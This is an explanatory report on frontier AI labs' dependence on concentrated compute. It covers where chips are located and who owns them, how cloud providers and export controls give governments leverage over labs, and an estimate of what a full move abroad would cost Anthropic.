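# Compute concentration and the mobility of frontier AI labs

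## What does it mean for an AI lab to be tied to its compute?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. A few companies make nearly all of these chips, and a few countries host most of them. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expected the biggest US technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters that year, or about 2 percent of US GDP.

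This dependence matters to governments because whoever controls the chips may be able to influence how a lab behaves. A lab that relies on machines in one country may also find it hard to leave, even if its leaders come to dislike the government there.

### Training and inference

Current AI models consist of billions of numbers called weights. During training, chips run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to reduce its errors. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a customer asks a question and chips use the weights to compute an answer.

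Training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing some 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Over the same period, the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Compute therefore grew about fourfold each year, with better chips accounting for a factor of 1.3 or 1.4. To make up the difference, developers had to spend roughly three times as much each year, mostly on more chips.

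Labs pay for more compute because it has improved their models fairly dependably. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a model's error falls as a power law of the compute used to train it. Each further 10% cut in error requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, so a lab that wants steady progress needs exponentially growing clusters. The laws predict general error much better than they predict skill at any particular task. Developers also tend to put a cluster's chips in one place, because communication between distant sites slows the work.

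Running a single copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) to train and only a few to run. But a popular product runs many copies at once, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that a model in high demand needs thousands of chips to serve its users.

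Sources disagree on whether training or inference takes more chips. Sastry and colleagues hold that inference takes the majority, based on company estimates from around 2021 that ranged from 60 percent at Google to 90 percent at Amazon's cloud business. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, from August 2026, training has historically dominated the big cloud companies' spending, and inference and continuing research have taken a growing share only recently. The older estimates probably covered workloads such as web search and translation, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a lab without compute cannot serve its customers, and its next model is delayed by a month for every month the shortage lasts.

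### One chip, from design to lab

Nvidia designs the B300, an AI chip whose production it stepped up in 2025, but does not manufacture it. Nvidia's February 2026 annual report describes a "fabless" strategy, in which outside firms handle every phase of production. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, prints the circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin silicon layer that wires them together, a step called advanced packaging.

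Memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, more than double the amount in its earlier H200.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the finished product, which customers typically receive as whole racks of servers. The racks go into a building with a large electricity supply. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding networking and cooling, and developers now plan campuses on the scale of gigawatts. A lab can't use its chips until the site has power, so time to power matters as much as the hardware's delivery date. Time to power is the time from the decision to build a data centre until it has electricity and can run.

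The lab usually doesn't own the data centre it uses. Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), buy the machines and rent them out. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, attribute this to cost, because AI needs so much compute that most developers find it impractical to build and maintain their own data centres. The lab therefore has a contract and a remote connection, and its engineers can use a B300 without ever seeing it. Google DeepMind is an exception because its parent company designs chips and owns data centres.

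A lab can switch to a different designer's chip, such as a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium, but this only partly reduces its dependence. Those chips need the same three components (wafers, packaging and memory) from the same small group of makers, who cannot quickly produce more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes the three components as in tight supply relative to demand since 2023. Packaging was the worst bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the worst, and all three memory makers have effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

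### Four kinds of move

Full relocation means moving a lab's legal seat, leadership, staff, money, model weights and compute out of its home country. People often use "leaving" much more loosely. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, an essay on European hopes of attracting Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon, Leicht complains that people picture a lab as an ordinary software firm that will move if its engineers can be persuaded to prefer Paris to San Francisco. It helps to separate four things a lab might do.

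An AI lab can change its legal seat by reincorporating elsewhere, which doesn't require moving its offices. Nvidia, which is headquartered in Santa Clara, California, changed its incorporation from California to Delaware in 1998. A lab can also move its leaders and staff, which depends on visas, families and whether people can be persuaded to go. It can place compute abroad by installing chips in another country and finding power for them, or by having a cloud company do so on its behalf. Or it can send workloads abroad without moving any chips, by renting machines already in another country and transmitting weights and data to them over a network. Egan and Heim write that in 2023, Chinese organisations denied advanced chips by US export controls (rules that require a government licence for sales abroad) could still rent the use of such chips through the cloud.

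Imagine a lab called Larch, incorporated in Delaware, with 2,000 employees in San Francisco and a contract for 200,000 chips in Ohio. Its shareholders vote to create a parent company in Dublin, which gives Larch an Irish legal seat. Its engineers stay in San Francisco and keep using the chips in Ohio, and a US cloud company, acting under US law, can still cut off their access within hours. Suppose instead that Larch had stayed in Delaware and rented 50,000 chips in Norway to serve its European customers. Much of its daily computing would then run abroad, but the company would still be incorporated and headquartered in the US.

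The Norwegian version is overseas expansion, in which a lab adds offices or compute abroad but stays under its home country's law. Leicht thinks moving a whole lab to Europe is unrealistic in the near term but would welcome large-scale expansion that puts a sizeable minority of US labs' compute and business in allied democracies. Regulatory flight, which means moving a company or its work to a jurisdiction with lighter rules, could in principle take any of the four forms.

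### When dependence becomes leverage

Leverage over a lab is the ability to change its conduct by threatening to withhold something it needs. This requires that the lab cannot find a substitute in time and that whoever controls the thing can withstand the consequences of withholding it. Larch's need for its chips is therefore not enough on its own to give anyone leverage over it.

Suppose a lab loses *v* in each month it goes without the thing, and needs *T* months to find a substitute. It then stands to lose about *v* × *T* if the holder carries out the threat. This product is small if the lab barely uses the thing (*v* is close to zero) or if another supplier can step in next week (*T* is close to zero), and the lab can then ignore the threat. The lab has reason to give way only when *v* × *T* exceeds what it would lose by doing what the holder wants. Withholding usually hurts the holder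 too, through lost sales or damaged relations. When that loss is larger than anything the holder could gain, the lab may well refuse, expecting the holder to back down.

For compute, *v* is large. Leicht overstates this in calling frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", because people matter too. Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about the same data and compute that had been available before. But talent cannot make up for a missing cluster over the year or two in which a lab has to keep up with its rivals. *T* is also large, because even companies with budgets in the billions wait months or years for big chip orders.

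The cost to the holder is the least certain of the three. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia bore the loss from the government's decision, and a government can probably tolerate such a loss more easily than a company whose shareholders want the sales. Chip makers and cloud companies may therefore be able to cut a customer off but have little wish to do so. Nvidia also argues that its exclusion from the Chinese market helped competitors build their own base of customers and developers. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible, because each use of the threat gives buyers a reason to look for substitutes, which shortens *T* for the next time.

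### Why compute and not something else

The idea that compute is a particularly good means of controlling AI, in the form later work uses, comes from Sastry and eighteen coauthors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They credit T. Hwang (2018) as among the first to point to the role of compute. They added a systematic comparison of the inputs to AI development (data, algorithms, compute and skilled people), asking which of them an authority could observe and control. They find that compute is better suited to this than the other inputs because of four properties.

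A large compute cluster is *detectable*. Tens of thousands of chips in one place need a building the size of several football fields, with power lines and cooling equipment to match. Outsiders can spot most such sites in satellite images, although an owner could hide one underground, and the images don't show what is running inside.

Compute is *excludable*. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and capacity that one user is occupying is unavailable to anyone else. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

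Compute is also *quantifiable*, unlike the talent of a research team, which has no comparable unit. Officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory, so they can set numerical thresholds in rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The last property is the *concentrated supply chain*, which strengthens the other three. One manufacturer dominates the production of advanced chips, and it relies on a single maker of lithography machines. This means an authority has few firms to monitor, and a customer they turn away has few alternatives.

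The paper focuses on deep learning, an especially compute-intensive branch of AI, and acknowledges that this biases its analysis towards finding compute important. The focus seems right for describing frontier labs, since deep learning is what they do.

 

The power to exclude a lab from compute lies with whoever physically holds the chips, and with any government that can give that party orders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* observes that export controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale and notice when a middleman diverts it through a third country, but that the controls themselves provide neither ability. Egan and Heim note that a seller cannot take back an exported chip, whereas a cloud company can suspend a customer's access at any time. A lab that rents its chips is therefore much more exposed to being cut off than one that owns them.

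None of this depends on which country the chips are in. A data centre in Norway is as visible as one in Ohio and as easy to shut down, though different people can order the shutdown. The four properties explain why somebody can control a lab's compute, but not whether the lab can choose who does. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a lab that moved abroad but kept renting from US cloud providers would still be within the US government's reach, so real independence would require moving chips, employees, money and intellectual property together.

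This dependence on compute may not last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* accepts that compute is necessary and excludable but warns that the types of compute suited to AI development could change. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A frontier lab benefits less than those figures suggest, because rivals can use the same savings to build stronger models, which the lab must then match. How long this competition will keep labs dependent on scarce chips is a separate question from whether they can move the chips they have.

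## Where is the compute of frontier labs, and who owns it?

Most of the chips that frontier labs use are probably in the United States, and two of the leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very few of the chips they use. Published figures for the US share of the world's compute range from 54 to 78 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted.

### How much of the world's compute is in the US?

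Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) gives the best current estimate. It puts the US share of the AI compute supplied since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production, so in principle it covers the whole market rather than a sample of well-known sites.

The US share of new compute has been rising. It was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. China received 18 percent of the chips over the whole period but less than 10 percent of the compute, because its chips are slower on average.

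Customs records can miss smuggled chips, however. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. H100-equivalents (H100e) measure chips by their peak operations per second relative to Nvidia's H100. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, chip makers had sold 20.2 million H100e worldwide through 2025. If the top of the smuggling range were right, China would have closer to 15 percent of that total than 10 percent. Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics give some reason for suspicion, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

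Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) gives the 54 percent figure, which is the US share of hyperscale companies' data centre capacity at the end of 2024, measured in megawatts of power available to computing equipment. These data centres run email, storage and web search as well as AI. Europe and China each had roughly 15 percent of the total. A later Synergy count, reported in TechInsights' *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, puts the US share at 55 percent in the third quarter of 2025, up from 52 percent three years earlier.

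This figure is a partial measure even of data centres in general, because hyperscale companies had only 48 percent of the world's data centre capacity at the end of 2025 (Synergy Research Group, *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the figure, 54 percent, as the US share of "worldwide compute capacity", which Synergy did not measure.

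Megawatts are also a poor guide to compute, because chips differ in how much work they do with the same power. Epoch AI's site estimates imply about 1,240 H100e per megawatt at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, which uses recent Nvidia chips, and about 790 at Anthropic's main site in Indiana, which uses Amazon chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. A megawatt at the Texas site therefore represents about 2.6 times as much compute as one at the Inner Mongolia site, so China looks stronger when capacity is measured in power rather than operations.

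*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of an older and much-quoted Epoch AI figure, compiled 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and attributed 75 percent of their total performance to the US and 15 percent to China. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total in March 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because outsiders can verify so few Chinese systems. The US share is close to the 72 percent from customs data, which is mildly reassuring, but with so little coverage the agreement could easily be chance.

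The customs-based figure is the most useful of these for judging whether labs can leave, because it counts AI chips by their computing capacity and doesn't depend on companies announcing their sites. However, it doesn't show which lab uses the chips.

### The labs and their landlords

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or about 30 percent of all the compute that chip makers had sold. The table lists each developer's total beside the main sites that researchers have identified. Because the totals are for December 2025 and most of the site figures are for late 2026, a large new site can exceed its lab's total.

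| Lab | Compute used, Dec 2025 (median and 90% range, million H100e) | Main identified sites | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Stargate Abilene, Texas: 824 MW | Oracle |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Papillion, Nebraska: about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | New Carlisle, Indiana: 1,037 MW | Amazon |
| | | Colossus 1, Memphis, Tennessee: about 300 MW in March 2025 | SpaceXAI |
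| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio: 676 MW | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee: 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI |
| Alibaba | no comparable estimate | Zhangbei, Hebei: about 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips | Alibaba |

OpenAI is the only one of the five US labs to have disclosed its compute over time, measured in power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Roughly half of its 2025 compute served customers and half went to research and training. The lab rents nearly all of it. Crusoe developed the Abilene campus, Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* infers from the pace of construction that the last two were running by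 November. The 824 MW in the table combines Oracle's figure with that extrapolation.

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counted seven US locations with active development and projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. Such plans can change. OpenAI has pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and the town of Lordstown, Ohio, home to one of the sites, has banned further data centres. Stargate also has plans abroad, including in the Gulf.

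Anthropic rents compute from the most varied set of owners. Its largest known site is the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, part of a collaboration with Amazon called Project Rainier. Amazon owns the chips there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the campus's capital cost at $39.3 billion so far and projects that it will reach 1,925 MW in early 2028. Rainier also extends beyond Indiana. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was using a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips across three states. That same month, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 of them were in Indiana. Some of the others may be in Canton, Mississippi, where Amazon has a 284 MW site, but Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* marks Anthropic's use of it as speculative.

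Roles are divided even further at a former coal plant on the New York shore of Lake Ontario. Google designed the chips, AI XPV Platform owns them, the cloud firm Fluidstack leases the buildings, and Anthropic is the likely user, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*. The site drew 42 MW in August 2026 and should grow to 378 MW in early 2027. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. SpaceXAI built it for its own models and now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

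SpaceXAI is the clearest case of a lab that owns its machines. Its Colossus 2 data center has 1.475 million H100e, more than twice what the whole company used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put its power capacity at 946 MW on 6 November, unchanged from September, and ranked New Carlisle first. Newer Epoch AI data give 1,246 MW and return Colossus 2 to first place. The order of the two is uncertain with either figure, because only about 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

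Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' chips and compete for them with the parents' other products and, in Google's case, with cloud customers. The Papillion site provides a small fraction of the compute Google DeepMind uses. Meta's next large site, Hyperion in Louisiana, should reach 1,632 MW in 2028. The infrastructure tracker TensorFeed lists an outside investor, Blue Owl Capital, as a partner in Hyperion.

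Much less information is available about Chinese labs. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's site data, includes Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei but no site for DeepSeek. The H20 chips at Zhangbei are a slower type that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. The best-documented site with Chinese chips is the Huawei centre in Inner Mongolia, which has about one-eighteenth of the compute of Colossus 2.

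### Three maps of the same chips

The country where a chip is located, the country whose company owns it, and the country whose technology it contains are not always the same. When they differ, each country's government has its own basis for intervening.

The first corresponds to what lawyers call the territorial principle, under which a state has authority over what happens on its soil. The second corresponds to the nationality principle, under which a state can give orders to its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Export controls work through the third, because they can still apply to a US-designed chip in another country.

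The maps differ for Larch, the imaginary Delaware lab that rents 50,000 chips in Norway. Suppose a US cloud company owns the data centre and has filled it with Nvidia B300s. The chips are on Norwegian soil, so Norway can inspect the building, enforce a court order there or cut off the electricity. But the US government could order the cloud company to suspend Larch's account, because the company is American. The chips are also designed in the US, so Washington could refuse licences for replacements and for the next generation, although the 50,000 chips already installed would keep running.

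If the cloud company sold the data centre to a Norwegian firm, only its ownership would change. The US could no longer give the owner a direct order. It would have to persuade Norway's government to act, or threaten to block the new owner's next delivery of chips.

The third map also depends on which part of the technology is considered. Larch's chips are American-designed but made in Taiwan, and their memory may well be South Korean. Alibaba's Zhangbei site is in China and Chinese-owned, but its chips are American-designed. Huawei's data centre comes closest to being Chinese on all three maps, though Huawei would still benefit from foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get memory from abroad.

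The US has most of the world's AI compute, whether measured by location, ownership or chip design. Its share by location is 72 percent, according to customs data. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, excluding SpaceXAI and smaller US firms. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60 percent, and Google and Amazon designed most of the rest, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, from the Croatian technology site Bug.hr. The location and ownership shares are nearly equal, but they cover different sets of chips. Amazon's chips in Ireland count towards US ownership but not US location, and the reverse is true of a foreign company's chips in Texas.

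Richardson and colleagues studied how much computing infrastructure US companies control outside the US. They point out that earlier work, including a map of public cloud GPUs by Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2024), looked mainly at where compute is located. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned data centres, supercomputers and clouds in 123 of them, worth $360 billion in total. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of value was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of the total value.

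These numbers are rough. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building, and used investment as a stand-in for compute. They also counted operators, meaning companies that run a facility or provide its cloud service, which may not own the chips. More importantly, they could not identify any operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total. US companies operated about three-quarters of the remaining value. The true US share could be well above or below 48 percent, but the data are hard to reconcile with a minor US presence. US companies may also run data centres that other countries have paid for on their own soil.

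Chinese labs, by contrast, use some chips that China neither hosts nor owns. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated, to within an order of magnitude, that China had access to about 2.8 million H100e, including chips it rents abroad. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that the chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of the total and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Much of this rented compute is in Southeast Asia. A count by location leaves it out of China's share, so the 10 percent figure from customs data understates what Chinese labs can use.

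In response, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more compute than roughly 760 H100s provide. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences or face restrictions on future exports. The rule can affect a data centre in Malaysia that has no US owner, because the owner wants more Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

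### The compute that nobody has located

No public source shows where all of a frontier lab's compute is. In a Redwood Research essay on whether labs could leave the US, Woodruff argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres there. Woodruff adds in a note that there are no good estimates covering every frontier company, but that the claim seems true of planned data centres. Epoch AI has since estimated how much compute each lab uses, but not where it is.

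At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 471,000 H100e in operation, equal to about 40 percent of what Anthropic was using. Abilene had 255,000, or about 15 percent of OpenAI's total. Other known sites account for some of the rest, but outsiders often cannot tell which customers are using a cloud company's building, or how much of it each one uses.

The site data are also incomplete, covering about 26 percent of the world's AI compute in March 2026. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and has prioritised the largest. Smaller data centres are easier to miss, and a lab might well use them to serve customers in Europe or Asia, since inference does not need one enormous cluster. Most of the unlocated compute is probably in the US too, given where the chips have gone, but the share abroad could be larger than the site data suggest.

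The uncertainty is greatest for Google DeepMind, whose total compute Epoch AI estimates at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100e. Google owns the chips but doesn't publish how it divides them among its lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

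## What would a full move abroad cost a lab?

Even if no government tried to stop it, a frontier lab leaving the United States would have to find new compute and the money to pay for it, persuade its staff to come, deal with its existing contracts and keep its customers during the move. The costs are easiest to estimate for Anthropic, because it listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish its finances. Those that can be quantified come to roughly a tenth of Anthropic's value. The cost of falling behind its rivals during the move is harder to estimate and could be several times larger.

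Leaving pays only if

*A* − *M* − *D* > *H*

where *A* is the value of operating abroad, *M* is the cost of moving, *D* is the loss from delay, and *H* is the value of staying under the home government's demands. Say that Larch, the imaginary Delaware lab, would be worth $100 billion if its government left it alone and $85 billion if it gave in to the government's demands. If it would also be worth $100 billion abroad, it should leave only if moving and delay together cost less than $15 billion. If dearer power and lost customers would reduce its value abroad to $90 billion, the limit falls to $5 billion.

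### The compute a lab would need

A site with as much compute per megawatt as OpenAI's campus in Texas would need about 960 MW to match the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Anthropic's needs have grown since. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's analysis of its prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

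Serving customers took at most 27 percent of that spending. Most of the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A lab that had to move quickly could therefore keep selling its existing models from a much smaller site. At the scale of late 2025, 27 percent of Anthropic's compute would need about 260 MW. That is half the planned capacity of Stargate Norway, a 520 MW OpenAI project that Grimm cites in *Building liberal compute* as evidence that Europe can host large data centres.

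But a lab in that position could not train its next model, and its customers might not wait long. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 47 percent in the third, to $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a few months in which Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', though he also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Growth was still fast, and one quarter is weak evidence, but the slowdown suggests that customers notice within months when a lab's models fall behind.

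### What a year's delay costs

The best available estimate of the cost of waiting for compute comes from the Carnegie Endowment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a hypothetical 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

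The model's costs include chips, construction, electrical systems, cooling, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. Revenue comes from renting out Nvidia GB200 chips at an initial price of $10 an hour. The model assumes that customers use 70 percent of the available hours, that rental prices fall as newer chips appear, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. It covers twelve years, adds an estimate of the business's value after that, and discounts future money by about 6 percent a year after inflation. The US data centre is worth about $10 billion on these assumptions.

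A one-year delay reduces that value by $543 million. This is much less than a year's revenue because the model assumes the income is delayed, not lost. Receiving $10 billion one year late costs about $570 million at a 6 percent discount rate, so discounting accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

Doubling the price of electricity costs less, at $441 million, because power is a small part of the budget. At the model's US price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW data centre at full capacity would use about $66 million of electricity a year and earn nearly $200 million a month. A company should therefore be willing to pay twice the US price for power if that lets it open a year earlier. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers $172 million. Cheap land and labour make little difference, because chips and other computing equipment account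 for 70 to 80 percent of the initial investment and cost much the same everywhere.

The country ranking mostly follows construction speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes 22 months from project approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 months in the US. Most of the other countries need two to three years. The UK needs 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. Reaching full capacity then takes about another year.

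A data centre is worth most in the UAE, 3.5 percent more than in the US, which ranks second. Finland and Canada follow, then India in fifth, and Germany is last. The order is sensitive to build time. An extra year's delay in the US would drop it to fifth, while building there nine months faster would put it first.

The baseline also leaves out the war between the US and Iran in early 2026. A short war that delayed construction by six months would put the UAE about 1.7 percent behind the US, and a prolonged one would put it sixth, 7.8 percent behind. Even these scenarios may be too mild, because they assume that insurers charge 0.5 or 1 percent of the investment each year, while one estimate after the fighting began put war insurance at $5 million for $100 million of cover. If an owner had to pay that rate every year on a whole data centre, the UAE would fall much further behind.

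I would not be right to treat the timelines as precise.

The US figure is based on about twenty projects, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with a grid connection. The researchers raised these to 18 and 30 months because queues have lengthened, then averaged the two. They have less confidence in the other countries' figures, and the UAE's depends heavily on a single project, Stargate UAE. The figures also exclude the time needed to get permits and a source of power, so a lab arriving abroad without a site would wait longer.

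### From 100 megawatts to a campus

Project Rainier, Amazon's data centre programme for Anthropic, is often described as a 2.2 GW campus, 22 times the size of the data centre in the Carnegie model. If the cost of delay grows in proportion, each year of waiting for a replacement would cost 22 × $543 million, or about $11.9 billion.

Scaling up the building costs this way is reasonable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say their analysis is similar for a 1 GW site, because spending on servers, networking and most construction rises roughly in proportion to capacity. The exceptions, such as substations, are a small share of the total cost.

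The length of the delay is a bigger problem for the calculation. Developers often avoid the queue for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, which works well for a few hundred megawatts but is difficult for several gigawatts. A 2.2 GW campus would therefore probably take longer to build than the model's 100 MW data centre. But large campuses open in stages, so a lab could use the first buildings while the rest were under construction.

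The $11.9 billion is also a loss to the data centre's owner, which in Anthropic's case is usually a cloud company. The lab loses whatever it would have earned with the compute. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That is an average, and the next dollar of compute might earn less, but it suggests the lab could lose considerably more than the data centre's owner.

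Most importantly, the model assumes that a delay postpones a data centre's income without reducing it. A frontier lab's rivals would use the extra year to train better AI models and win its customers. Better AI models also help a lab's researchers build the next ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this compounding effect, but a model of a single data centre cannot capture its cost. The $11.9 billion is best read as a lower bound on the combined loss to a lab and its landlord.

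### Contracts, staff and customers

Anthropic would still have to pay for American data centres if it moved out of them. It has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. Tom's Hardware reports that the company owes these minimums whether or not it uses the machines, and that it can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

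If Anthropic spread these payments evenly and moved abroad at the start of 2029, it would still owe Amazon about $81 billion and Google about $72 billion, or roughly $150 billion in total. The true figure could be higher, because payments rise as more capacity arrives and this estimate excludes about $161 billion of chip leases with Broadcom. It could be lower if the suppliers let Anthropic pass the capacity on to other labs, which would probably want it. The SpaceXAI contract is much easier to leave, because Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

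At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it is due to issue. The $150 billion is a tenth of that, so even if the business were just as good abroad and lost no ground to competitors, the US government's demands would have to cost Anthropic about a tenth of its value before leaving made sense. If the move set Anthropic back so far that it lost half its value, the loss would be $750 billion, and the rent would hardly matter.

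Staff would be cheap to relocate, but anyone who refused to go would be hard to replace. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Zvi. Paying each $1 million to relocate would cost $5.3 billion, less than two months' rent at the full SpaceXAI rate of $3.1 billion a month. But some people would refuse at any price, and they could find work at a rival lab without leaving San Francisco. Relocation payments may also persuade fewer employees once they can sell their shares. Most existing shareholders can sell freely within 180 days of the listing, so many employees will be able to sell by late May 2027.

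Anthropic has staff abroad to build on. In September 2025 it planned to triple its international workforce and hire for more than 100 positions in Dublin, London and Zurich, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Those offices make it easier to sell and support Claude in Europe, but they are far from able to replace the research staff in California.

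The US accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and 47 percent of all its sales went through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If no government objected, American customers could keep buying from a lab that had moved abroad, but some would hesitate. Even small losses of revenue are expensive. In the Carnegie model, 5 percent more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5 percent. A lasting 5 percent fall would presumably lower the value by a similar amount, which is more than a year's delay would.

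A cautious lab would keep its American compute running until the replacement was ready. This would avoid most of the lost revenue, but the lab would have to pay for two sets of machines for a while. It would also remain exposed to the US government throughout the move, so this approach only works if the government doesn't object.

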